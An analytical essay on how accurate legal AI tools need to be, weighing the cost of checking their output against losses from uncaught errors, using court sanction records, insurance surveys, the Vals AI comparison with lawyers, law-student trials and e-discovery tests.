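AI tools still make mistakes, but so do lawyers, and law firms have always had to work with imperfect drafts. Artificial Lawyer's *If We Achieve Legal AI Perfection* compares AI tools to a car that goes where the driver steers it only 80 percent of the time, which nobody would keep. It says lawyers accept such tools anyway because senior lawyers correct junior ones, partners correct them both, and clients ask for further changes. An imperfect draft can be corrected during this review, but a summary that goes straight to the client skips it.

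Most mistakes are also cheap. Drozdov and colleagues found that about three in five failed answers on Legal Research Bench got all of the most heavily weighted points right. But a few expensive mistakes can make up most of the total cost. If one mistake in 50 costs $100,000 and the other 49 cost $100 each, the average is about $2,100, and that one mistake accounts for 95 percent of the total.

Users usually can't tell which individual answers are wrong, but they can often tell which kinds of answer are more likely to be wrong. The models that Lincoln and colleagues tested almost always named the parties to a contract correctly but often got its annual value wrong. A firm could therefore check the values and not the names. To do this, it needs error rates for its own documents, and it will still miss occasional errors in the answers it doesn't check.

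The time lost to checking AI output depends on the task. Artificial Lawyer quotes David Wang, head of innovation at the law firm Cooley, as saying "you can't have efficiency without accuracy", and points out that 30 minutes of checking cancels out 30 minutes saved. LexisNexis' *Why legal AI doesn't need to be perfect to be powerful* (2025) argues that a lawyer can correct a draft that is 70 percent right much faster than they can write one from scratch, and that output with 80 to 90 percent accuracy can save hours a week. LexisNexis sells legal AI tools and cites no measurements for these figures.

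An AI product that makes mistakes may save time on some legal tasks but not on others. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to write a standard letter and 15 minutes to correct the product's draft. The product saves 45 minutes even if every draft contains a mistake. On an open research question, looking for a missing authority can take as long as the original research, so the saving may disappear.

The weakest step is the claim that users have to check everything, because that depends on what a check costs and what it prevents.

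### When a check pays

A check reduces the expected loss from errors in proportion to its catch rate, so it pays when:

*error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of the check*

The table shows the error rate above which a $100 check saves more than it costs. One column assumes the check catches 80 percent of errors, and the other assumes it catches 20 percent, as might happen when the errors are omissions.

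| Average loss from an uncaught error | Check catches 80% | Check catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 25% | 100% |
| $1,250 | 10% | 40% |
| $5,000 | 2.5% | 10% |
| $50,000 | 0.25% | 1% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.0125% | 0.05% |

A firm can skip even the better check on a product that gets 10 percent of its answers wrong if the average error costs less than $1,250. Errors in sorting old contracts by type, so that lawyers can find a precedent, probably cost less than that, since a wrong label wastes a few minutes of someone's time. Errors in reporting the last day on which a tenant can renew a lease probably cost more. If a wrong date costs $50,000, the check saves more than it costs even for a product that is right 99.5 percent of the time.

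The error rate has to be measured for the same unit of work that the check covers. A product that gets 90 percent of points right makes about six errors in a 60-point memo. If a $1,000 review catches 80 percent of them, it saves money when the average error costs more than about $210. At 90 percent accuracy, a firm can therefore leave many single answers unchecked, but hardly any long memos.

A cheaper check is also worth making in more cases. If a lawyer can confirm an answer in five minutes at a cost of $25, checking a product with a 10 percent error rate saves money once the average error costs more than about $310.

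The rule compares checking with not checking, so it can mislead anyone deciding whether to use the product at all. In the table, a worse check is worth its cost less often, but that doesn't make the unchecked product any safer. Suppose the product errs on 10 percent of outputs and each error costs $50,000, so that an unchecked output costs $5,000 in expected losses. The check that catches 80 percent of errors lowers the total to $1,100, including the cost of the check, and the one that catches 20 percent lowers it to $4,100. If a lawyer could do the same work from scratch for $1,000 and err 1 percent of the time, the total would be $1,500. The product is cheaper than the lawyer with the better check but costs nearly three times as much with the worse one.

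### What errors have cost in court

The best public record of losses is Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had grown to 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

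The problem may now be shrinking. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. However, the counts for recent quarters may still rise, because he also adds older cases as he finds them. The total grew by 1,622 in the eleven months after Bloomberg Government's count, about 230 more than the sum of the four quarterly figures.

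Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares an earlier count of about 955 US cases with the roughly 40 million cases filed in the country since the start of 2023, or about one in 41,000. That ratio is not an error rate for AI, because nobody knows how many of the 40 million cases involved AI. Clio also points out that the count includes only hallucinations that someone caught.

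Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, whether or not the court penalised anyone. When the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) analysed the entries on 12 October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 US entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 158 of the lawyers' entries recorded a payment, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. These sums include opponents' legal fees as well as fines.

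The yearly figures for all US cases are similar. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted 524 cases in 2025, of which 97 led to monetary sanctions and 59 to disciplinary referrals. The most common range for monetary sanctions was $1,000 to $5,000, and only four exceeded $50,000.

Looking up every citation can be worth the cost even when penalties are modest. Suppose a lookup costs $2 and catches 95 percent of invented cases, and one uncaught invention in ten leads to a $3,000 penalty. Each uncaught invention then costs $300 on average, so lookups save money if more than 0.7 percent of citations are invented. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, 6.57 percent of its citations did not exist or named the wrong case.

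Spending $100 to read each cited opinion is harder to justify by fines alone. With the same $300 average loss and an 80 percent catch rate, this would save money only if more than 40 percent of citations were wrong. The better reason to read the opinions is that a bad argument can harm the client.

### Malpractice claims and insurance

A client who loses money because of bad advice can sue the lawyer, and such claims can far exceed any fine. In 2026, the insurance broker EPIC surveyed thirteen insurers that together cover more than 80 percent of the 200 highest-revenue US law firms. Eight reported more malpractice claims than the year before, the first rise in five years, and seven reported more AI-related claims.

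Eileen Garczynski, the survey's author, explains in Snape (2026), *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, that insurers had worried about AI for several years without seeing claims. Claims have now begun to appear, but the figure of seven refers to insurers, not claims, so AI could still account for a very small share of the total. Conflicts of interest remain the largest cause of claims.

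The most expensive claims come from deals. Sullivan (2026), in *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks*, reports that nine of the thirteen insurers had set aside money for at least one claim above $100 million in the past two years. Only one of the 15 claims of that size appears to have involved litigation. Sullivan does not attribute these claims to AI, but they suggest that court records are a poor guide to the worst losses AI could cause, because a missed clause in an acquisition may never come before a judge.

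Lloyd's Market Association asked underwriters for their opinions in mid-2025 because the market had no claims data on AI. Of the four lines of insurance in its analysis, they thought AI could do the most damage in professional indemnity, which covers bad advice to clients.

So far, AI has changed the terms of malpractice insurance more than its price. According to Brown & Brown's *2026 Market Trends*, premiums per lawyer have stayed largely flat, although large firms face a harder market. Most insurers in EPIC's survey planned to raise rates in 2026, but Snape reports that plentiful capacity has kept the market stable.

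Some insurers have started to exclude AI. Berkley has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for several types of policy, including professional liability. Crawford (2026) warns in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* that under such wording, a law firm's policy might not cover a claim over invented citations. In May 2026, Insurance Insider US reported that brokers had seen some sweeping exclusions in lawyers' policies but that these were not yet widespread. Sean Burke, a broker, says in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* that the vast majority of law firms' policies have no express AI exclusion. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

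Failing to check AI output can endanger a firm's insurance cover even if the policy has no AI exclusion. Crawford expects some insurers to argue that a lawyer who relied on unverified AI output did not provide a "professional service", which is what the policy covers. Burke thinks an insurer might argue this about a brief citing six fictitious cases that nobody had properly verified. He also expects firms without documented AI rules to lose access to the best insurance terms within 12 to 18 months.

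This matters for the cost rule because the firm's own loss depends on whether the insurer pays. Suppose an error causes a $1 million claim and the firm's deductible is $25,000. If the insurer pays the rest, a $100 check that catches 80 percent of errors saves the firm more than it costs when the error rate is above 0.5 percent. If the insurer refuses, that threshold falls to 0.0125 percent. A firm that plans to use output unchecked should therefore calculate its loss as if it had no insurance.

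### Losses the rule handles badly

A single average loss describes a sanction poorly because the money is often the smallest part of the penalty. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, which Vaquill AI describes, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. A judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from representing his clients in an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Courts have also struck out briefs, which hurts the client more than the lawyer, so a firm that counts only its own losses will check too little.

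The penalty also depends on what the lawyer does next. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

The harm from a mistake about privilege, the rule that lets a client keep exchanges with a lawyer confidential, is even harder to estimate. Suppose software misses one such exchange among 10,000 emails and the client's lawyers hand it over to the other side. A US court can order its return, but the opposing lawyers may already have read it. Nobody can know in advance whether the missed email will be harmless or reveal the weakest point in the client's case.

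Some losses don't depend on the accuracy of the AI's answer. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe a warning from the Lloyd's Market Association that a professional who puts a client's private documents into a public AI model could breach the duty of confidentiality.

The rule can also fail when one mistake affects many documents. The insurer Chubb warns that an AI system may repeat the same error across hundreds or thousands of transactions. Suppose a product reviews 2,000 contracts, each with a 1 percent chance of an error that costs $5,000. If checking a contract costs $100 and catches 80 percent of errors, it prevents an average loss of only $40 per contract, so under the rule, the check is not worthwhile.

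If the errors are independent, the product will make about 20, costing around $100,000, and will rarely make more than 30. But the 1 percent could instead be the chance that the product misreads a clause that all 2,000 contracts share. The expected loss would still be $100,000, but the firm would have a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million, which could ruin it, and would otherwise lose nothing.

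However, shared errors are much cheaper to find. If the product has misread all the contracts, a lawyer who checks ten of them is almost certain to notice. Those ten checks cost $1,000 and prevent nearly all of the expected $100,000 loss, even though none of them would be justified if the rule were applied to each contract separately. A firm can therefore protect itself against shared errors by checking a small sample before it relies on the rest, provided the sample includes every common type of contract.

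Repeated errors complicate insurance too. As Francis-Pike and colleagues explain, an insurer may treat the resulting losses as one claim, with a single limit and deductible, or as many separate claims. With a $10,000 deductible, a firm with 2,000 losses of $5,000 each would receive nothing if they counted as separate claims, but up to the policy's limit if they counted as one $10 million claim.

### Is it enough to beat lawyers?

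Expecting perfection from software makes little sense if the people it replaces are less accurate. The main direct comparison of AI and lawyers is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, the October 2025 study that tested ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. Practising lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions within two weeks, using any tools they liked except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing its source.

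Accuracy counted for half of the overall score, authoritativeness (citing valid and relevant sources) for 40 percent, and appropriateness (whether the answer was clear enough to share with a client) for 10 percent. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. On accuracy, the products scored between 79 and 81 percent and the lawyers 71, according to LawNext. On authoritativeness, the legal products averaged 76 percent, ChatGPT scored 70, and the lawyers scored lower. The products also outscored the lawyers on appropriateness.

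LawNext reports that the lawyers took about 23 minutes per question on average, while the products took seconds or minutes.

Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer that reached the right conclusion could still lose one or two, so an accuracy score of 80 percent does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. The lawyers lost many points despite reaching the right conclusion because their answers were short. On a question about the Federal Trade Commission's power over nonprofit organisations, they explained the basic rule but not the exceptions and scored 18 percent, while the products scored 80 to 100 percent.

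The lawyers gave fewer answers that scored zero, the mark for a missing or substantively wrong answer. One question asked about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers understood that it concerned securities and scored 100 percent. Some products treated it as a real estate question and scored between 3 and 80 percent. If a wrong answer does much more harm than an incomplete one, the lawyers' answers could have done less harm overall despite their lower average score. But some of the products' zeros may have been harmless, because Counsel Stack and Midpage together returned nothing seven times, which any user would notice.

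Vals AI also reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75 percent of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of nine points on the questions they won. Together, these margins would put the products about 21 points ahead overall, but the overall scores, which are the safer guide, put them between five and nine points ahead.

The study's results also don't cover the three largest research platforms, because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and vLex withdrew before publication. At least one participant was a customer of Vals AI. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* points out that the lawyers had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervisor to send back weak answers. The study therefore compares AI with a lawyer's unreviewed work, not with what a good firm sends its clients. But the products answered in July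 2025, and models have become much better at legal research since then, so a repeat of the study today would probably show a larger lead for AI.

Suppose a product costs less than a lawyer and makes fewer errors on some task, and that its errors are no more expensive. Replacing the lawyer's unreviewed work with the product's would then reduce the expected loss, and waiting for 99 percent accuracy would leave clients worse off.

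One objection is that an AI product repeats its errors. Ten lawyers reviewing a set of contracts will probably not all misread the same clause, but one product may misread it in every contract, at every firm that uses the product. Francis-Pike and colleagues expect insurers to start modelling the risk that one flaw in a widely used AI platform leads to many claims at once. This risk is a good reason to check samples and to limit reliance on any one product. It is a weaker reason to prefer a less accurate lawyer, particularly since a developer can correct a shared flaw for every user once someone finds it.

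Another reply is that clients want someone to hold responsible for mistakes. A client can sue a lawyer, who usually has insurance, but may have no useful claim against a software company. Testudo, an AI insurance specialist cited by Insurance Insider US, says that vendors transfer liability to the firms that use their tools and that nobody is naming the vendors in these negligence cases. Artificial Lawyer expects clients to want a lawyer to blame even if AI becomes 99.9 percent accurate.

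A partner is already responsible for a junior lawyer's errors but does not repeat all of the junior's research, so being responsible for work does not determine how much of it has to be checked. If a product does that research better than the junior, switching to it is justified as long as the partner still reviews the result and catches the product's errors about as often as the junior's. Dropping the partner's review would need more evidence, because the study did not compare AI with work that a partner had already corrected.

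## What review by lawyers catches

Professional rules make lawyers responsible for finding the mistakes in AI output before anyone relies on it. There is little direct evidence of how many they find. The best sources are court decisions about reviews that failed and experiments in which law students used AI.

### The duty to check

The main national guidance in the US is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in 2024. It advises lawyers to maintain a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and to check its output. As Williams explains, the right amount of checking under the opinion depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

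New York's courts adopted a rule on AI, Part 161, in March 2026, and it took effect on 1 June. It permits AI and offers a model rule that each judge may adopt. Under the model rule, anyone who files AI-assisted papers must carefully review them and independently make sure that they contain no invented cases, statutes or other material. The filer's signature certifies that this review took place. People who represent themselves have the same duty.

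English law similarly requires lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources before they use it to advise a client or address a court. The High Court stated this duty in its 2025 decision in *Ayinde*, which Mullen (2026) quotes in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI research, just as they would be responsible for relying on a trainee's.

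### Procedure in place of evidence

Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, studied the rules, ethics opinions, reports and training materials that govern AI in the state's courts. He argues that they all require "appropriate reliance", which means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The two measures of this for a given tool and task are how often users accept correct output and how often they reject incorrect output.

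One of the training courses tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate" and whether it is acceptable. A state bar report tells legal aid groups to track their own error rates. But the state bar has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

Williams argues that institutions fill this gap with procedures such as written policies, training courses and human sign-off. A policy of verifying all output gives a lawyer no guidance on where to look or how long to spend. The court system approves AI tools for its own staff, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular legal task. Pilot projects produce some evidence, but firms run them on whatever documents are at hand and do not share the results.

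This criticism is strongest for errors that are expensive to find. A lawyer can look up every citation without knowing how often the product invents cases, and Williams accepts that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate tools. Error rates matter more when a full check costs too much. Williams writes that the lawyer can then decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts that are easy to verify, pay for the full check anyway, or check what is practical and accept the remaining risk.

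Williams also argues that the statistics litigators use in document review do not apply to drafting, because each generated document is unique. That seems too strong, since a firm that finds serious errors in 12 of its last 200 memos has some evidence of how likely the next memo is to contain one, even though no two memos are alike.

### How many errors remain

The earlier formula for expected harm, without the harm term, gives the share of outputs that are still wrong after review:

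*remaining error = error rate × (1 − catch rate)*

The table applies this formula to invented numbers.

| Product's error rate | Catch rate | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 30% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 30% | 1.4% |

Suppose a product's error rate falls from 10 percent to 2 percent. Because errors are rarer, the lawyers reviewing its work read less carefully, and the share of errors they catch drops from 80 to 30 percent. The share of outputs that reach the client with an error then falls only from 2 to 1.4 percent, a 30 percent reduction, even though the product makes 80 percent fewer errors.

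A smaller improvement could leave the client worse off. If the product's error rate only halves, to 5 percent, and the lawyers' attention drops by the same amount, the error rate after review rises to 3.5 percent. The lawyers would still have to catch at least 60 percent of errors to keep the client from being worse off.

The catch rate is the share of errors that are in work someone checks, multiplied by the share of those errors that the check finds. If lawyers check 60 percent of outputs, chosen at random, and find 90 percent of the errors in them, the catch rate is 54 percent. Rules and policies mainly affect the first share. The second depends on the kind of error and can be low for omissions.

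The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. Suppose a product makes errors in 2 percent of its outputs, and reviewers catch 30 percent of those errors but wrongly change 1 percent of correct outputs. Review then removes errors from 0.6 percent of all outputs and adds them to 0.98 percent. It would do more harm than good, even before counting the cost of the lawyers' time.

### What studies have measured

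Williams says that existing studies of legal AI do not measure how likely a reader is to detect an error. Research on other kinds of work suggests that this likelihood may vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

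Both conditions are common in legal work, where correcting an answer may mean reading several cases. But the participants were not lawyers, and according to the report, automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A lawyer who signs a court filing is more accountable than someone labelling data.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a study of legal AI in India, surveyed 380 law students about how often they verified AI output. Students who had come across invented citations reported checking more often. The paper attributes this to the bad experience, but it could also be that students who check more find more invented citations. The survey relies on students' own accounts and does not show how many errors they find.

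The same paper reports tests of the models themselves, which could be confidently wrong about recent changes to statutes. The rate of these high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7 percent, so a model's confidence is not a good reason to skip checking its answer.

A firm could measure its catch rate by planting errors in drafts before review and counting how many its lawyers find, as long as someone removes the rest before the drafts go out. If the lawyers found 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimate would be 70 percent, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 48 to 85 percent. Alternatively, two lawyers could review the same drafts separately. If the first finds 12 errors, the second finds ten, and eight are on both lists, the first has caught eight of the second's ten, which suggests that the first lawyer's catch rate is 80 percent. This method overestimates the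 catch rate if both lawyers tend to miss the same errors.

### A policy that nobody followed

Review failed on both sides of *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. Across three filings, the two sides cited six cases that did not exist, which the court discovered when it tried to look them up. It sanctioned all four lawyers in June 2026.

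The city's lead lawyer was a partner at a Texas firm that had recently acquired an AI research tool. The firm's written policy required its lawyers to verify the tool's output independently, and most of the training courses she attended in 2025 included AI-related topics. She still filed two documents containing four invented citations without verifying them. The court also found that she knew the tool was not designed to cover Mississippi law.

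Williams uses the case to argue that procedure cannot replace evidence, because the policy did not specify how much verification the tool and task required. The court's order gives this argument little support. The lawyer did not verify the citations at all, so she could have ignored a more detailed policy just as easily. She also had important evidence about the tool, that it was not designed for the state whose law she was researching, but she used the tool anyway.

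The lead lawyer on the other side practised alone and had no AI policy. She said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but the court did not believe her. Each side also had a local lawyer whose signature appeared on the filings. One discussed the drafts with her colleague but did not check the citations. The other let his colleague add his signature to documents he had not read. Every filing therefore carried two lawyers' signatures, but none of the four lawyers had checked whether the cases existed.

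The errors were easy to find, but the lawyers had missed all of them because nobody had checked. After the court demanded an explanation, one of the local lawyers had every citation in her side's filings checked. The check turned up a fake quotation, other misstatements of the law and a second use of one of the invented cases.

Getting caught did not always stop lawyers from repeating the mistake either. In March 2026, two months after apologising to the court, the lawyer who practised alone filed two more documents that cited invented authorities, this time in a bankruptcy case.

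The fines ranged from $1,000 to $3,500. The court also barred the two lead lawyers from appearing in new cases there for two years, removed all four lawyers from the case and referred them for disciplinary proceedings. It had already cancelled the trial. Both clients had to find new lawyers, though the plaintiff could choose to represent himself instead.

### Three lawyers and an invented rule

In *Withers*, two lead lawyers skipped the check and two local lawyers left it to them. The case that Judge Mullen decided in May 2026 involved Pinsent Masons, a large British law firm with a supervision policy and two experienced lawyers above the one who used AI. An insolvency practitioner was moving to a new firm, and Pinsent Masons had applied to transfer his cases to a replacement. The draft order would also have released him from liability for his past work. Mullen asked what power the court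 had to do this for liquidations.

A recently qualified solicitor asked the question of an AI program the firm was piloting. The program produced the text of a numbered rule that expressly gave the court this power. The real rule with that number deals with who may apply for a transfer. The solicitor sent the invented text to a senior associate without mentioning AI.

The senior associate had once looked for such a power and found none. She assumed her junior colleague had found something she had missed. The solicitor then drafted a letter to the court with the AI program, and the partner responsible for the case replied that it looked "good to go". He had taken the quotation at face value. The senior associate gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already checked it.

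The solicitor asked the program again for the exact wording. Its answers repeated the invented text but included several warnings to verify it on the government's legislation website. One answer included an estimate that this would take a few minutes. The letter went to the court nine minutes after the last warning. The solicitor's only apparent change was to remove the quotation marks.

When Mullen pointed out that the rule did not exist, the firm sent a second letter, also drafted with AI, which said the text summarized several provisions. The senior associate had checked that the provisions cited in the new letter were accurate. But the explanation was false, since the text had come from the AI program and not from anyone's reading of those provisions. She could not have discovered this by checking the references and would have had to ask her colleague how the first letter was drafted.

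Mullen accepted that neither supervisor had meant to mislead the court, but found that both should have checked the quotation. He made no final findings of fact about any of the lawyers, and the junior solicitor had not given evidence. The firm reported itself to the solicitors' regulator.

According to the witness statements before Mullen, the false statements were in the two letters, and AI played no part in the documents supporting the application. Some coverage, including Goodman's Law Gazette article, nevertheless described the problem as inaccurate AI-generated evidence. The episode was a failure of both governance and technology, though Goodman attributes it only to governance. A simple check would have caught the error, but the program's output contained a made-up rule and at one point attributed the quotation to the solicitor's own message.

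Several layers of review help much less when each reviewer relies on the others. Suppose three lawyers can each catch 80 percent of errors. If they review the work independently, together they will miss 0.8 percent. If the second and third trust the first and each catch only 10 percent of the errors that reach them, the three will miss about 16 percent.

One remedy is to tell reviewers when they are looking at AI output. Michael Kennedy of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard told Goodman that anyone there who passes on work created with AI must say so, confirm that they have checked it and be able to provide the sources. Such a rule would have alerted the supervisors at Pinsent Masons if the junior solicitor had followed it. The firm's policy already required users to fact-check all AI output.

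A lawyer's review matters most when nobody else will look for errors. Mullen points out that applications like this one are uncontested, so there was no opponent to notice the mistake. Alex Smith of the software company iManage makes a similar point to Goodman about contracts, where an AI mistake may stay hidden until something goes wrong.

### Trials with law students

Court decisions show only the errors that got through, so they cannot show how often review works. Experiments come closer to measuring this. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Access to GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

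*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested two newer tools: o1-preview, a general OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and the 2024 version of Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses retrieval. In the study, 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan each did six tasks, with two done without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The researchers randomised which tool a student used for which task.

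The tasks resembled the work of a first- or second-year lawyer. They included a client email, a memo for a partner, a nondisclosure agreement and an analysis of a complaint (Law360, *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*). The students received training in the tools beforehand, and the grading was blind. The grades covered accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*).

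The table shows the main results reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve Work Quality and Efficiency* (2025).

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of the six tasks | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Reduction in time, on five of the six tasks | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Hallucinations in all the submitted work | 11 | 3 |

The gains in quality came mostly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. Evidence that the tools improved accuracy was mixed, except for o1-preview on the complaint, where the students had to focus on a single document. Neither tool improved the quality of the nondisclosure agreement.

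If every student finished every task, students produced 254 pieces of work with each tool. The hallucination rate was then about one for every 23 pieces with o1-preview and one for every 85 with Vincent AI. According to the 2025 abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students using Vincent AI produced roughly as many hallucinations as students working without AI.

These counts describe the work the students handed in, after any corrections they made, so they correspond to the remaining error in the formula. To calculate the catch rate, the researchers would also need the number of hallucinations in the tools' original output.

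A second trial suggests that people using AI can also make good work worse. In the trial, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 law students worked through a sequence of tasks on one client problem. Students who used AI to synthesise the legal materials did that task 50 to 70 percent better than those who did not. They also did better on the next task, a legal analysis that everyone completed without AI, so early use of AI did not seem to weaken their reasoning.

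In the last stage, every student used AI to revise a memo. Weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. Part of this could be chance, because a draft that scores unusually well once tends to score lower the next time, and no comparison group revised without AI. If the effect is real, it is an example of the problem described above, where changes to correct work add new errors.

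### Does checking use up the time saved?

The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj calls one objection to legal AI the "verification-value paradox". As Williams summarises it, AI's efficiency gains create a greater need to check its output by hand, which often leaves little net benefit. Magesh and colleagues, quoted in Legal Dive, similarly warned in their study of research tools that lawyers might have to verify "each and every proposition and citation", which would undercut the promised efficiency gains.

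The paradox is a claim about three quantities:

*net time saved = time without AI − time with AI − extra checking time*

In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, time reductions with the two AI tools ranged from 12 to 37 percent. For a task that takes three hours without AI, that would save 22 to 67 minutes. The trial's times presumably include any checking the students chose to do. If a practising lawyer then spent another 20 minutes looking up every citation, AI would still save 2 to 47 minutes. If the lawyer instead spent 90 minutes reading the cited cases, the work would take 23 to 68 minutes longer than without AI.

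The published abstract also reports productivity gains of 50 to 130 percent, but these are a poor guide to whether the paradox holds. Finishing a task in 37 percent less time increases output per hour by only 59 percent, so the gains must reflect more than speed, and better-written work does not give a lawyer extra time for checking.

The results for Vincent AI are evidence against a strong version of the paradox. Students using it finished most tasks faster, and their work contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. They did not need extra checking to bring hallucinations down to the usual level.

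The results for o1-preview are less favourable. Spending 20 minutes checking each of the 254 pieces of work would take about 85 hours. Even if the checks caught all 11 hallucinations, each one would take nearly eight hours to find.

The trial cannot settle the question for law firms. Hallucinations are only one kind of error, and omissions take longer to find. The students also had no client to protect and faced no court sanctions, so they may have checked less than a careful lawyer would, and more checking would reduce the time saved.

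Both tools are also about two years old, and current ones are more accurate on many legal tasks. Greater accuracy reduces the time a lawyer spends correcting errors, but it does not shorten a full check. A lawyer checking ten cited opinions must read all ten, even if none is wrong. The check gets shorter only if the lawyer has good grounds for skipping part of it, and Opinion 512 accepts prior testing as such grounds. The paradox is therefore hardest to escape for lawyers who have no error rates for their own tool and task, which is nearly all lawyers if Williams is right about the state of the evidence.

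## Testing a product on the customer's own documents

A customer that wants to know a product's error rates on its own work can test the product on its own documents. Litigators already do something similar in discovery, where they use random samples to estimate how many relevant documents their review missed. US courts accept that such reviews miss some.

### How courts came to accept measured error

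Lawyers can badly overestimate how many of the relevant documents a search has found. In an experiment David Blair and M. E. Maron published in 1985, experienced lawyers using keyword searches believed they were finding at least 75 percent of the relevant documents but were finding about 20 percent, as Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues recount in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026).

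In the 2010s, many litigators turned to technology-assisted review, in which lawyers label some documents as relevant or not and a program learns from those labels to rank the rest. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack argued in 2011 that this could be more effective and efficient than having people read everything. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) gives some of the figures behind that argument, taken from a 2009 exercise on 569,034 emails. The results ranged from 86.5 percent recall with 67.3 percent precision to 69.2 percent recall with 88.4 percent precision.

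In 2012, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* was the first federal decision to approve computer-assisted document review. The judge relied on studies of its accuracy and on the party's planned quality checks. The federal rules require a reasonable search proportionate to the needs of the case, not a perfect one. Lawyers commonly accept recall of 70 to 75 percent, but Ahmadia and colleagues warn against any fixed target, since a high-stakes patent case may need higher recall than a routine employment dispute.

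Courts have begun to treat generative AI the same way. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in July 2026, LinkedIn used a language-model product to decide which documents were relevant, and people checked samples of its decisions. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) explain in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that the court applied the ordinary standards and refused to make LinkedIn disclose its error estimates, because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific gap in the documents LinkedIn produced. A party may therefore have good reason to measure its errors without having to show the results to its opponent.

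### What tests of generative AI have found

Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave have published two tests of the software company Relativity's aiR for Review. In this product, lawyers write a prompt describing what makes a document relevant, and a language model applies that description to each document.

One test, in the same issue of the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, used a client's closed matter, a response to a regulator's subpoena. Two lawyers who had led the original review re-reviewed 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files and found 559 relevant ones. The product marked 554 as relevant, 469 of them correctly, for a recall of 83.9 percent and a precision of 84.7 percent. It marked another 368 as borderline. Counting those as relevant too would raise recall to 96.2 percent but cut precision to 58.4 percent.

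The product did much worse on some of the client's material. One topic in the subpoena covered only 2023. The product found all 17 documents on that topic but also flagged 76 others, largely because it could not use the documents' dates. It was also ineffective at sorting the client's workpapers by topic. Many of these were templates, or depended on linked files and cover pages that the product could not use. The test ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so current products may do better.

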